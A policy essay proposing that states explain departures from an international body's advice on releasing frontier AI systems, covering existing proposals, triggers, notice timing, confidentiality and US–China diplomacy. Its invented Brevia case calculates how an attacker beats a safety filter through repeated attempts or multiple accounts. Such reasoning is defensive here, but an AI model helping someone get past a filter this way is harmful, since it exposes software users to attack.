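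Ho and colleagues also compare ways of monitoring states. The least intrusive is self-reporting, as under the Paris Agreement. ICAO and FATF go further by checking countries' rules and sometimes their enforcement. Inspecting large data centres, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, would go further still. States would probably find more intrusive monitoring harder to agree on. A duty to explain goes only a little beyond self-reporting, so it should be among the easier schemes to negotiate.

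*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using trade to enforce standards. An International AI Organization would certify states, not companies, against minimum standards, much as ICAO and FATF assess countries. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also stop selling those states specialised chips. The organisation might refuse to certify any state that had not written such bans into its own law. Sanctions usually require states to act together, but this rule would make them the default, so states would have to act together to avoid imposing them.

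Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a system that borrows from the IAEA and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. National regulators could eventually decide whether a developer may release a high-risk system. An international agency would align and monitor their rules, and only states with certified regulation could import the most advanced chips.

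*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023. Most of the writers who want limits on dangerous systems would enforce them by treaty. Others prefer non-binding agreements because they think competition between states and slow ratification rule out a treaty in the near future. The paper proposes a treaty under which states would have to pause development of a system if government AI safety institutes found its risks unacceptable.

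*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* uses WHO's Emergency Committee as one of its models but does not adopt WHO's combination of non-binding advice with a duty to explain departures. It proposes gradually placing obligations on states through conventions and tying their international reputation to regular assessments of their conduct.

| Proposal | Main models | Legal force | Pressure on a state that declines |
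|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' governance organisation | ICAO, FATF, IAEA | Standards that states choose to adopt | Possibly import restrictions or less access to AI technology |
| Trager and colleagues | ICAO, FATF, the International Maritime Organization | Certification against minimum standards | Import bans, and possibly no specialised chips |
| Belfield | IAEA, nuclear non-proliferation treaty | Binding safeguards | No advanced chips |
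| Scholefield and colleagues | Nuclear power and other high-risk industries | Treaty | Breach of the treaty |
| *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* | WHO, IAEA, IPCC, ICAO and others | Conventions, introduced gradually | Damage to reputation |

### Who gives the advice, and on what evidence?

A small committee of experts like WHO's would suit AI because it can meet at short notice. Ho and colleagues favour broad geographic representation on an expert body, but warn that it may make scientific agreement harder to reach. They also point out that such a body would have little research to use. When they wrote, research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce, while the latest IPCC assessment had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers.

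A committee on AI would therefore depend heavily on tests of particular systems. Evaluators can run some tests by using a system as a customer would, but others require access to its internals, such as its weights. Scholefield and colleagues report that safety institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on systems developed in their own countries. The committee would then have to judge a host state's decision using evidence supplied by that state. Joint testing could help, and the British and American institutes have already jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

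Honestly reported test results can still leave room for disagreement. Rewording a question can change a system's score substantially, and Britain's AI Security Institute has said that tests can't yet certify a system as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues summarise, thinks high scores are especially hard to interpret. A system that can't answer hard questions about biology probably can't help an amateur make a biological weapon, but one that can answer them may not be much help either. Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers to act, such as a controlled trial of whether amateurs succeed more often with the system's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead make developers show that their systems are safe, as companies in other dangerous industries must.

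A duty to explain would divide the burden of proof. The body would have to give grounds for advising restraint, and a host state that wanted to allow more would have to say why those grounds didn't apply or why its own safeguards were enough. The state couldn't just point out that the evidence was uncertain, because the body would have known that when it issued the advice.

### What sets the process off?

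The body couldn't examine every AI product, so it would need a rule for choosing among them. Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed use the amount of computation used to train a system. Their thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold difference. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵.

Computation is fairly easy to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to danger. A fixed computation threshold also goes out of date. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If the number of operations falls at that rate, a system that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would need only 10²⁵ in 2026, and a threshold of 10²⁶ would no longer cover it. Some researchers suggest revising thresholds every couple of months.

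A threshold based on what a system can do is closer to what worries other states. For example, the body might advise on any system that can find and exploit unknown flaws in common software. But as Belfield notes, people often learn what a system can do only after it has been trained, or even released. The body could use a computation threshold to decide which systems evaluators should test, and the test results to decide which systems need advice.

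Incidents should also trigger the process. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* cites the treaty that requires states to give immediate notice of a nuclear accident that could affect other countries. Scholefield and colleagues want to require companies to report harm caused by AI and to allow citizens to do so. The first victims may live far from the developer, so any state should be able to ask the body for a review. If the body then tightened its advice on a system already in use, the host state would need a new deadline to follow the advice or explain why not.

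### What could the body recommend?

The body could recommend testing before release, limited access, security measures or a delay. Its advice would have to be specific enough for a host state to know when it had departed from that advice. WHO's travel advice during COVID-19 often wasn't specific enough for this. The examples below are invented.

| Subject | Advice that any state could claim to follow | Advice that a reviewer could check |
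|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test the system thoroughly | Give an outside institute 30 days to test it, including a version without safety filters |
| Access | Release the system responsibly | For 90 days, admit only organisations that maintain widely used software |
| Security | Protect the weights | Reach level 4 on the five-level security scale published by RAND, an American research organisation |
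| Delay | Avoid a hasty release | Wait until the developer has fixed a named fault and outside testers have confirmed it |

Specific advice can be too demanding. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company had reached even level 3 on RAND's scale, the level at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees from stealing its weights. If the body had recommended level 4 at that time, every host state would have had to file an explanation. Those explanations could still have been useful if the states had reported what the companies lacked and when the companies expected to have it.

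Advice to delay a release should include an end date or a condition for ending it. Without one, a host state that had waited six months wouldn't know whether it still had to explain a release.

### How would the duty catch states that restrict too little?

WHO's 48-hour rule covers only measures that go beyond its advice. But with frontier AI, the greater danger to other countries comes from a host state that does less than an international body advises, so a duty to explain would have to cover restrictions that are weaker than advised or missing.

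A duty to explain would be harder to apply to frontier AI deployment than to actions governments take themselves. When a government closes its border, a minister has made a decision and officials know the date. But a government can restrict AI too little by doing nothing, and it may not know that a release is coming. According to Belfield, governments until recently learned of new frontier systems only when companies announced them or chose to give notice. Each host state would therefore need a domestic law requiring developers to tell a regulator about planned deployments.

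The body could then send the host state a form for every deployment covered by its advice. The state would answer that it was following the advice, allowing looser terms, or had no legal power to impose the terms. A state without the power to delay a release may need help drafting a law, whereas a state that has knowingly accepted the risk should have to defend its judgement. Requiring an answer every time would also prevent silence from being mistaken for adherence, as the EBA's rule does for bank supervisors.

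The number of forms should be manageable. Belfield expects international governance to focus on five to ten companies, and says that a company capable of a frontier training run carries out only one or two a year. That makes at most 20 runs a year. If each led to five separate deployments, host states would together fill in at most 100 forms a year.

States that restrict more than the body advises could send a shorter notice. Banning a system that the body considers acceptable may deprive residents of a useful service or protect a local company from competition, but it doesn't expose foreigners to the system. But if several states went beyond the advice for the same reason, the body would have reason to ask whether its advice was too lax.

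The host state should sign the notice even though the developer knows more about the system. Trager and colleagues would have national regulators deal with companies, partly to reassure states that an international organisation won't leak their developers' secrets. A duty to explain could work the same way. The developer would give the facts to its regulator, which would report the state's decision. If the developer reported directly to the international body, its government could avoid taking a position. Companies also run data centres in several countries, so the agreement would have to say which state reports. The state where the company has its headquarters is the obvious choice.

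### Notice before release or after it?

Suppose reviewers need 14 days to assess a notice and reply. If the notice arrives two days after a release, as WHO's deadline would allow, they reply 16 days after the release, whereas if it arrives 30 days before the release, they reply 16 days before it. How much the timing matters depends on whether the developer can reverse the deployment.

When customers use a system on the developer's own servers, the developer can tighten its safety filters, close accounts or withdraw the system. A late reply means more than two weeks of possible harm, but it can still prevent further harm.

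A developer can instead publish the weights for anyone to download. People with the weights can run the system on their own computers and remove its safety filters, and the developer can't recall their copies. A reply that comes 16 days later is too late to affect that release, though it can influence the next one. For open weights, the duty should therefore require notice before release and a wait until the reviewers have replied or their deadline has passed. The advice would remain optional even though the wait was binding, since the state could allow publication the day after the wait ended, whatever the reviewers said.

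Internal deployment is the hardest kind to cover. A company's staff might spend months using a new system to write software or help design its successor before any customer sees it. During that time a thief could steal the weights, or the system could do damage through the company's network. There is no public launch, so the body wouldn't know when to send a form.

Some of Belfield's proposals would give governments earlier warning. Companies would notify them before a frontier training run, and evaluators would test the system during and after training. Auditors could also monitor data centres, but one method he describes shows only whether a chip is in use, not whether it is training a new system or running one for the company's engineers.

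Under a duty to explain, a system could count as deployed once anyone outside the team that builds and tests it starts using it. The state would send the body a confidential notice before then. The rule would depend on the company's honesty unless auditors or employees could report a breach.

| Deployment | Can the developer reverse it? | When the notice is useful | Who could notice that it was missing |
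|---|---|---|---|
| Access for selected customers | Mostly | Before access begins, or soon after | Customers |
| General release on the developer's servers | Mostly | Before release, or soon after | Anyone |
| Open weights | No | Only before release | Anyone, but too late |
| Internal use | Yes, but not any theft or damage that has already happened | Before use spreads beyond the team that builds and tests the system | Employees and auditors |

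Early notice could reveal to rivals when a company plans to launch a product and what it can do. A fixed 30-day notice period could also do harm by delaying a system that would help repair a flaw criminals were already exploiting. In such cases, the duty could allow immediate release with an explanation within 48 hours, though never for open weights. Developers would be tempted to call ordinary launches urgent, so the body should publish how often each state used the exception.

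### Who would read the notice, and what would follow silence?

A detailed account of how an AI system attacks computers could help someone repeat the attack. Belfield expects safety institutes to share test results confidentially with partners and probably to publish versions without the sensitive details. Notices under a duty to explain could also have confidential and public versions. Before a release, only the reviewers and a few named officials in other governments would read the notice. On the day of the release, the body would publish what the state had allowed, a summary of its reasons and the reviewers' opinion. The test questions and security arrangements would stay confidential.

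Publishing states' explanations would give journalists and opposition politicians material they could use to question their governments, which WHO's secure website does not. For internal deployments, the body that receives the explanations could publish only yearly totals for each state, since even a short notice might reveal an unannounced product.

Expert and impartial reviewers would be hard to find. Many of the people who understand frontier systems work for the companies that build them or for the governments of host states. Trager and colleagues warn that states may try to use a monitoring organisation to obtain developers' technology, and a reviewer from a rival state might also want to slow a competitor down. The body could let experts from rival states submit written evidence but leave the opinion to specialists from elsewhere. Reviewers would normally need test results and descriptions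 of safeguards, not the model weights.

If a release went ahead before the host state had returned its form, the body would list it as an unexplained departure. Governments might want a stronger penalty. Scholefield and colleagues cite research which found that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. But if other states cut off chip supplies or banned imports whenever a state departed from the advice, the advice would in effect be binding.

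A penalty for failing to report would leave a state free to depart from the guidance. For example, a state that didn't file its report could lose access to other states' confidential test results until it did, while a state that openly rejected the guidance in its report would keep its access. As in the earlier model of a government's choice, such a penalty makes honest reports more likely but does little to make a government follow guidance it is determined to reject.

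### An invented case

Arden and Brevia are invented states. Each hosts a developer whose newest system can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs that exploit them. On 10 January the international body advises that developers of all such systems should, for the first 90 days, give access only to organisations that maintain widely used software, so that those organisations can repair flaws before attackers have the same tool.

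Arden follows the advice and says so on its form. Brevia decides to allow a general release and sends this notice:

| Item | Brevia's notice of 30 January |
|---|---|
| Advice | Access for 90 days only to organisations that maintain widely used software |
| Decision | From 1 March, any paying customer may use the system on the developer's servers. The developer will not publish the weights. |
| Reasons | Hospitals and small companies also need to find flaws in their own software, and the advice would exclude them. The developer's filter will stop customers from using the system for attacks. |
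| Evidence | In our regulator's tests the filter blocked 960 of 1,000 harmful requests. The full results are attached for the reviewers only. |
| Difference in risk | Criminals may try to get past the filter during the 90 days. We consider this risk acceptable because the filter blocks most requests. |
| Conditions for reconsidering | We will require the developer to restrict access within 24 hours if we confirm that a customer has used the system in an attack. |

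Three reviewers reply on 13 February. They accept that the advice would exclude some organisations with a good reason to use the system. But they think Brevia has misread its own test. The filter lets through 4% of harmful requests, and an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 4% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 87%.

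An attacker's chance of success might be higher than this if they learned from each refusal, or lower if they kept repeating the same request. The reviewers suggest that the developer close any account after five refusals, which would reduce the chance to about 18% for an attacker with one account. Ten accounts would raise it back to 87%, so the reviewers also recommend checking customers' identities.

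Brevia might adopt both suggestions and go ahead on 1 March. It would still depart from the advice, but the release would be safer than the one it first planned.

Brevia might also reject the suggestions. It would have met its duty, and on 1 March the body would publish the reviewers' opinion beside Brevia's reasons. The notice would still have some value, because officials who read it in January would have had a month to help the organisations with the most exposed software prepare.

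A better argument from Brevia might change the advice. If Brevia had shown that systems already free to download could find the same flaws, keeping the new systems from the public would protect very little, and the body might withdraw its advice for everyone, including Arden.

If Brevia had sent nothing, the body would have learned of the release on 1 March along with everyone else. It could still have listed the departure as unexplained and asked for reasons, but the month of preparation would have been lost.

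If Brevia's developer planned to publish the weights, the filter would be no defence, because users could remove it, and the developer would have no accounts to close. The reviewers would probably advise against publication, but their reply would be useful only if it arrived before 1 March.

Advance notice would also give researchers better evidence of influence than WHO's reports do. They could compare the release Brevia described in January with the one that took place in March. If Brevia added identity checks after the reviewers recommended them, the review would be a plausible reason. But a government that expected this comparison could leave an easy safeguard out of its first notice and add it later to look responsive.

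## Would the states that host frontier developers follow the advice and report?

The United States and China host most frontier developers, and neither has agreed to explain its decisions on AI releases to an international body. Both might follow advice that serves their own interests, such as guarding a system's weights against theft. They are less likely to follow advice to delay a profitable release. The EU and Britain look more willing to cooperate, but they host few frontier developers.

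### What governments have said and what they have agreed to

On 19 November 2026, President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would "oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Optional advice might not count as such regulation, but a treaty that obliged the United States to account for its departures from it probably would. His administration has also been leaving organisations that require reports from their members, including WHO and UNESCO.

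The administration has been more willing to talk to China directly. In September the two countries held their first dialogue on AI under the mechanism they use for trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reported that at a summit in Washington later that month they agreed to hold another exchange in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Neither commitment obliges a government to report a release. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House had not said when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other.

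Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, leads the American side in the AI talks with China. On 10 November he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An international body would advise on a similar subject, but stating this expectation in a speech did not commit either country. The next round was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

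The two governments have also described the same conversation differently. After the leaders met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Xinhua reported that Xi Jinping had called more generally for AI to remain under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both accounts. A reviewer could in principle check a state's conduct against Bessent's version, but Xi's is so general that almost any policy would fit it.

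China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). This position commits China to little as long as the UN's scientific panel can't tell governments what to do. Notifying foreign reviewers about a Chinese company's unreleased system would be a much bigger concession. China would also have to make it often, because DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their systems, and notice about open weights is useful only before release.

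The EU already requires developers that reject its code of practice to explain themselves. European authorities report under the aviation and banking rules, so a duty to explain would be familiar to them. But the AI Act gives the EU power over companies and doesn't commit the EU itself to answer to anyone else.

Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which China and the EU supported. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Britain has done more on testing. Its AI Security Institute examines frontier systems from American companies, so it could supply an international body with evidence even about systems developed elsewhere. (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, so the two governments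 would have to settle which of them reports on its systems.)

### Would restraint help a rival?

A state that delays a release may lose customers and influence to a rival that doesn't. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, as saying that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Each side therefore has a reason to ignore advice to wait, even if it accepts the evidence behind the advice.

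How much a rival gains depends on the advice. If the United States makes a developer protect its model weights better, rivals gain nothing and lose a chance to steal the weights. If it restricts a system that finds software flaws to the people who can repair them, it protects American hospitals as well as foreign ones. A general delay is harder to defend on these grounds. The body could give both states the same advice at the same time, and each could then learn from the other's notices whether it was holding back alone.

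Honest notices could also end restraint sooner, because a state that learns its rival has departed from the advice will probably depart too. A similar problem exists in health, where one rich country can hire the nurses that another stops recruiting from Malawi. It is milder there because governments rarely see another country's recruitment of nurses as a threat to their security.

### Could reports expose secrets?

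A rival might learn from a notice when a company plans to launch a system, how its safeguards work and where they fail. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on China and technology policy, told VOA that the durability of the US–China incident channel would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Separate confidential and public versions of each notice would reduce this risk, as would reviewers from third countries, but no procedure can rule out leaks.

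Even a company with a lot to protect thinks some information about safety can be public. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI systems, evaluate the most capable ones before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and say how it had responded. This is close to a duty to explain, except that it would fall on a company instead of a state.

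Officials in Beijing could read anything OpenAI published under this plan, so the company evidently thinks an explanation can be useful without the most sensitive details. But the plan is only a proposal, and OpenAI has an interest in a system that leaves the final decision to developers.

Secrecy is an old problem in aviation and health, where ICAO and WHO withhold some of what they learn. It is a harder problem for AI because the information may have military value and many of the experts who can understand it work for a rival state.

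### Few hosts, and evidence they control

Peer pressure works best when most peers follow the advice. ICAO can compare a state with almost 200 others, but if the United States and China both ignored advice on AI, ignoring it would be the norm among the main host states. This objection is largely new, because nearly every state has borders, airports and banks, while few host frontier developers.

The small number of hosts also helps, because the body would have few governments to persuade and few companies to understand. Two rivals can press each other, as the United States pressed the Soviet Union over the radar at Krasnoyarsk. States without frontier developers can apply pressure as customers. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said in Shenzhen that the lack of global governance of AI posed an "enormous risk". China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations in July, according to Asia Times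 (2026). If a host state had to publish its reasons for departing from advice, its partners could question them before adopting a system, though a poor country with few other suppliers might adopt it anyway.

Host states would also supply much of the evidence used to judge them, but their governments may not have it. Triolo said that before the United States and China could notify each other of serious incidents, each would need a domestic system for making large AI companies report them. Both countries would need a similar system for planned releases.

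WHO also depends on states for news of outbreaks. ICAO and FATF reduce this dependence through on-site visits, but China and the United States are unlikely to admit foreign inspectors to their leading AI companies soon. The body issuing the AI guidance could still test systems that are already on sale and check the results against what states had reported.

A law like the one OpenAI proposes would give the US government more information to pass on to the body. But under that proposal, a developer could release its system without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline for evaluating it. If CAISI had too few staff, it could miss many deadlines, and the body would then receive notices without test results to support them.

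Host states might share evidence because they would get evidence from other countries in return. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compares nine policy areas on criteria including whether harm crosses borders and whether some governments lack the capacity to act alone. It finds strong benefits from international work on model evaluations and incident monitoring. A government that learned of a fault from another country's tests could act before the fault harmed its own residents.

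### Old advice and stock explanations

A developer may release a system's successor before the body has finished its advice on the original. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a law article published by the Institute for Law & AI, describes an American rule that technology overtook. In 1992 Congress regulated devices for copying digital music, expecting digital tape recorders to become common in homes. Its definition of a digital recording left out files on computer hard drives, so a court later found that the law did not cover an early MP3 player.

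The article recommends frequent updates and a clear statement of each rule's purpose. Optional advice suits frequent updates, as WHO's changing recommendations on Ebola showed in 2026. A body for AI could also state the purpose of each recommendation, such as giving software companies time to repair flaws, so that a host state could judge whether the advice still made sense for a newer system. The recommendations would still need specific terms. The article cites the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's point that a speed limit of 55 is easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely.

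WHO had trouble keeping its travel advice up to date during COVID-19, and AI systems may change faster than an advisory body can learn about them. If the body can't keep up, it should withdraw outdated advice instead of asking states to explain why they departed from it.

Explanations can also become routine. A government might learn which phrases satisfy reviewers and send them with every release, and a developer could then present the lack of objection as approval. Experience in health and finance gives grounds for this worry. WHO challenged none of the COVID-19 measures that states reported, and some promises to comply in the EBA's tables are years out of date.

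Reviewers can make stock explanations less useful by saying publicly which reasons are inadequate and why. The state could still allow the release, but the developer could no longer claim that the reviewers had raised no concerns. A body with too few reviewers to do this for every notice would do better to give advice on fewer systems.

### Would an optional scheme delay binding law?

Governments may adopt a voluntary scheme to put off passing a law. WHO's recruitment code is some evidence of this, since it is still voluntary after 16 years. But the ozone agreements added binding limits only two years after a treaty that required little.

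OpenAI's proposal would turn some practices that companies adopted voluntarily into federal law, with penalties for companies that break it. But it would override state laws on the same risks, including stricter ones. An international agreement could avoid this by leaving countries free to adopt stricter rules. It could also set a date for deciding whether to make some of the advice binding.

The objection is strongest if governments would otherwise agree on binding rules. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, said that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If he is right, an optional scheme would delay little internationally, though it could still give governments an excuse not to legislate at home.

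### Which changes would matter most?

The earlier model of a government's choice can show how detection, penalties for silence and strict reviewers work together. As before, the government gains 5 by departing from the advice (b = 5), loses 8 if others know about it (r = 8) and loses 1 if it reports (k = 1). Reviewers are still lenient (j = 0.75), and there is still no penalty for silence (s = 0). This time the deployment is inside a company, so outsiders have only a 20% chance of finding out about it (q = 0.2).

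| Change | Cost of silence | Cost of filing | What the government does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 3 | Departs silently |
| Chance of detection rises to 80% | 6.4 | 3 | Departs and files |
| Expected penalty of 3 for silence | 4.6 | 3 | Departs and files |
| Stricter reviewers (j = 0.25) | 1.6 | 7 | Departs silently |
| Detection and penalty | 9.4 | 3 | Departs and files |
| Penalty and stricter reviewers | 4.6 | 7 | Departs silently |
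| Detection and stricter reviewers | 6.4 | 7 | Follows the advice |
| All three | 9.4 | 7 | Follows the advice |

This government follows the advice when it expects both that others will find out if it departs and that the reviewers will reject its excuses. No single change is enough to make it comply. Better detection or a penalty for silence leads it to report its departure, but it still departs. Stricter reviewers alone have no effect, because the government can avoid them by staying silent.

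A larger penalty could replace better detection. With strict reviewers, the expected penalty must exceed 3.4. If the chance of being caught is 20%, the actual penalty must exceed 17, which is more than twice what the government loses from a known departure.

Better detection can also reduce what a government gains by departing. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then planned a missile that would enter an orbital path but strike before completing a full orbit, which would comply with the treaty's text while avoiding American early-warning radar. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes how the United States expanded its warning systems until they could track such missiles. By the time the Soviet Union agreed to ban them in 1979, they offered less surprise, so it had less to lose by giving them up.

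None of the three changes would be enough if the gain from departing were much larger. Even if reviewers rejected every reason, this government would lose 9 by filing, so it would still depart if it gained 10. Competition with a rival could easily produce a gain of that size. The government would then follow the advice only if it would lose more from a known departure, perhaps because customers abroad would refuse the system, or if it would gain less from departing because the rival was waiting too.

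### Compared with plain advice and binding rules

Governments could instead set up a body that gives advice and asks for no reports, or they could agree on rules that bind.

| | Advice without reporting | Advice with a duty to explain | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Quick to set up and revise | Slow to agree, then quick to revise | Slow to agree and usually slow to revise |
| Participation | Easiest to accept | Harder, because states accept a legal duty and outside review | Hardest |
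| Restraint | Depends on persuasion and on pressure that already exists | Can add to this if others can detect departures and reject weak reasons | Potentially the most, but only for states that join and only if others can enforce the rules |

A duty to explain takes longer to establish than advice alone because the duty is legally binding, so states would have to negotiate it as they did the IHR amendments. The United States and China could start sooner by promising in their dialogue to notify each other when they depart from the advice, without making this a legal duty. Their incident channel would not be a substitute because it deals with emergencies, while a notice of departure could arrive before anything had gone wrong.

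Wide participation is useful only if the arrangement changes what states do. Suppose the body would advise restrictions on 100 releases. If every host state accepts plain advice and it changes 10% of the releases, the total is 10. If states responsible for 60 of the releases accept a duty to explain and the arrangement changes 25% of those, the total is 15. Binding rules that change 90% of the releases they cover would do better than either if they covered only 17. (These numbers are invented too.)

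Binding rules look attractive by this count even if few states join, but the count gives every release equal weight, however dangerous it is. If the United States stayed out, binding rules might cover 17 releases and still miss most of the most capable systems. Plain advice would at least reach American officials, who could follow it when they chose to.

Given the administration's current position, the United States would probably accept nothing more than plain advice from an international body. It might go further in talks with China alone, but those depend on the wider relationship. The two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and new American limits on advanced AI chips had caused friction before the November summit, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade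 consultations, either government could suspend it over tariffs or chips.
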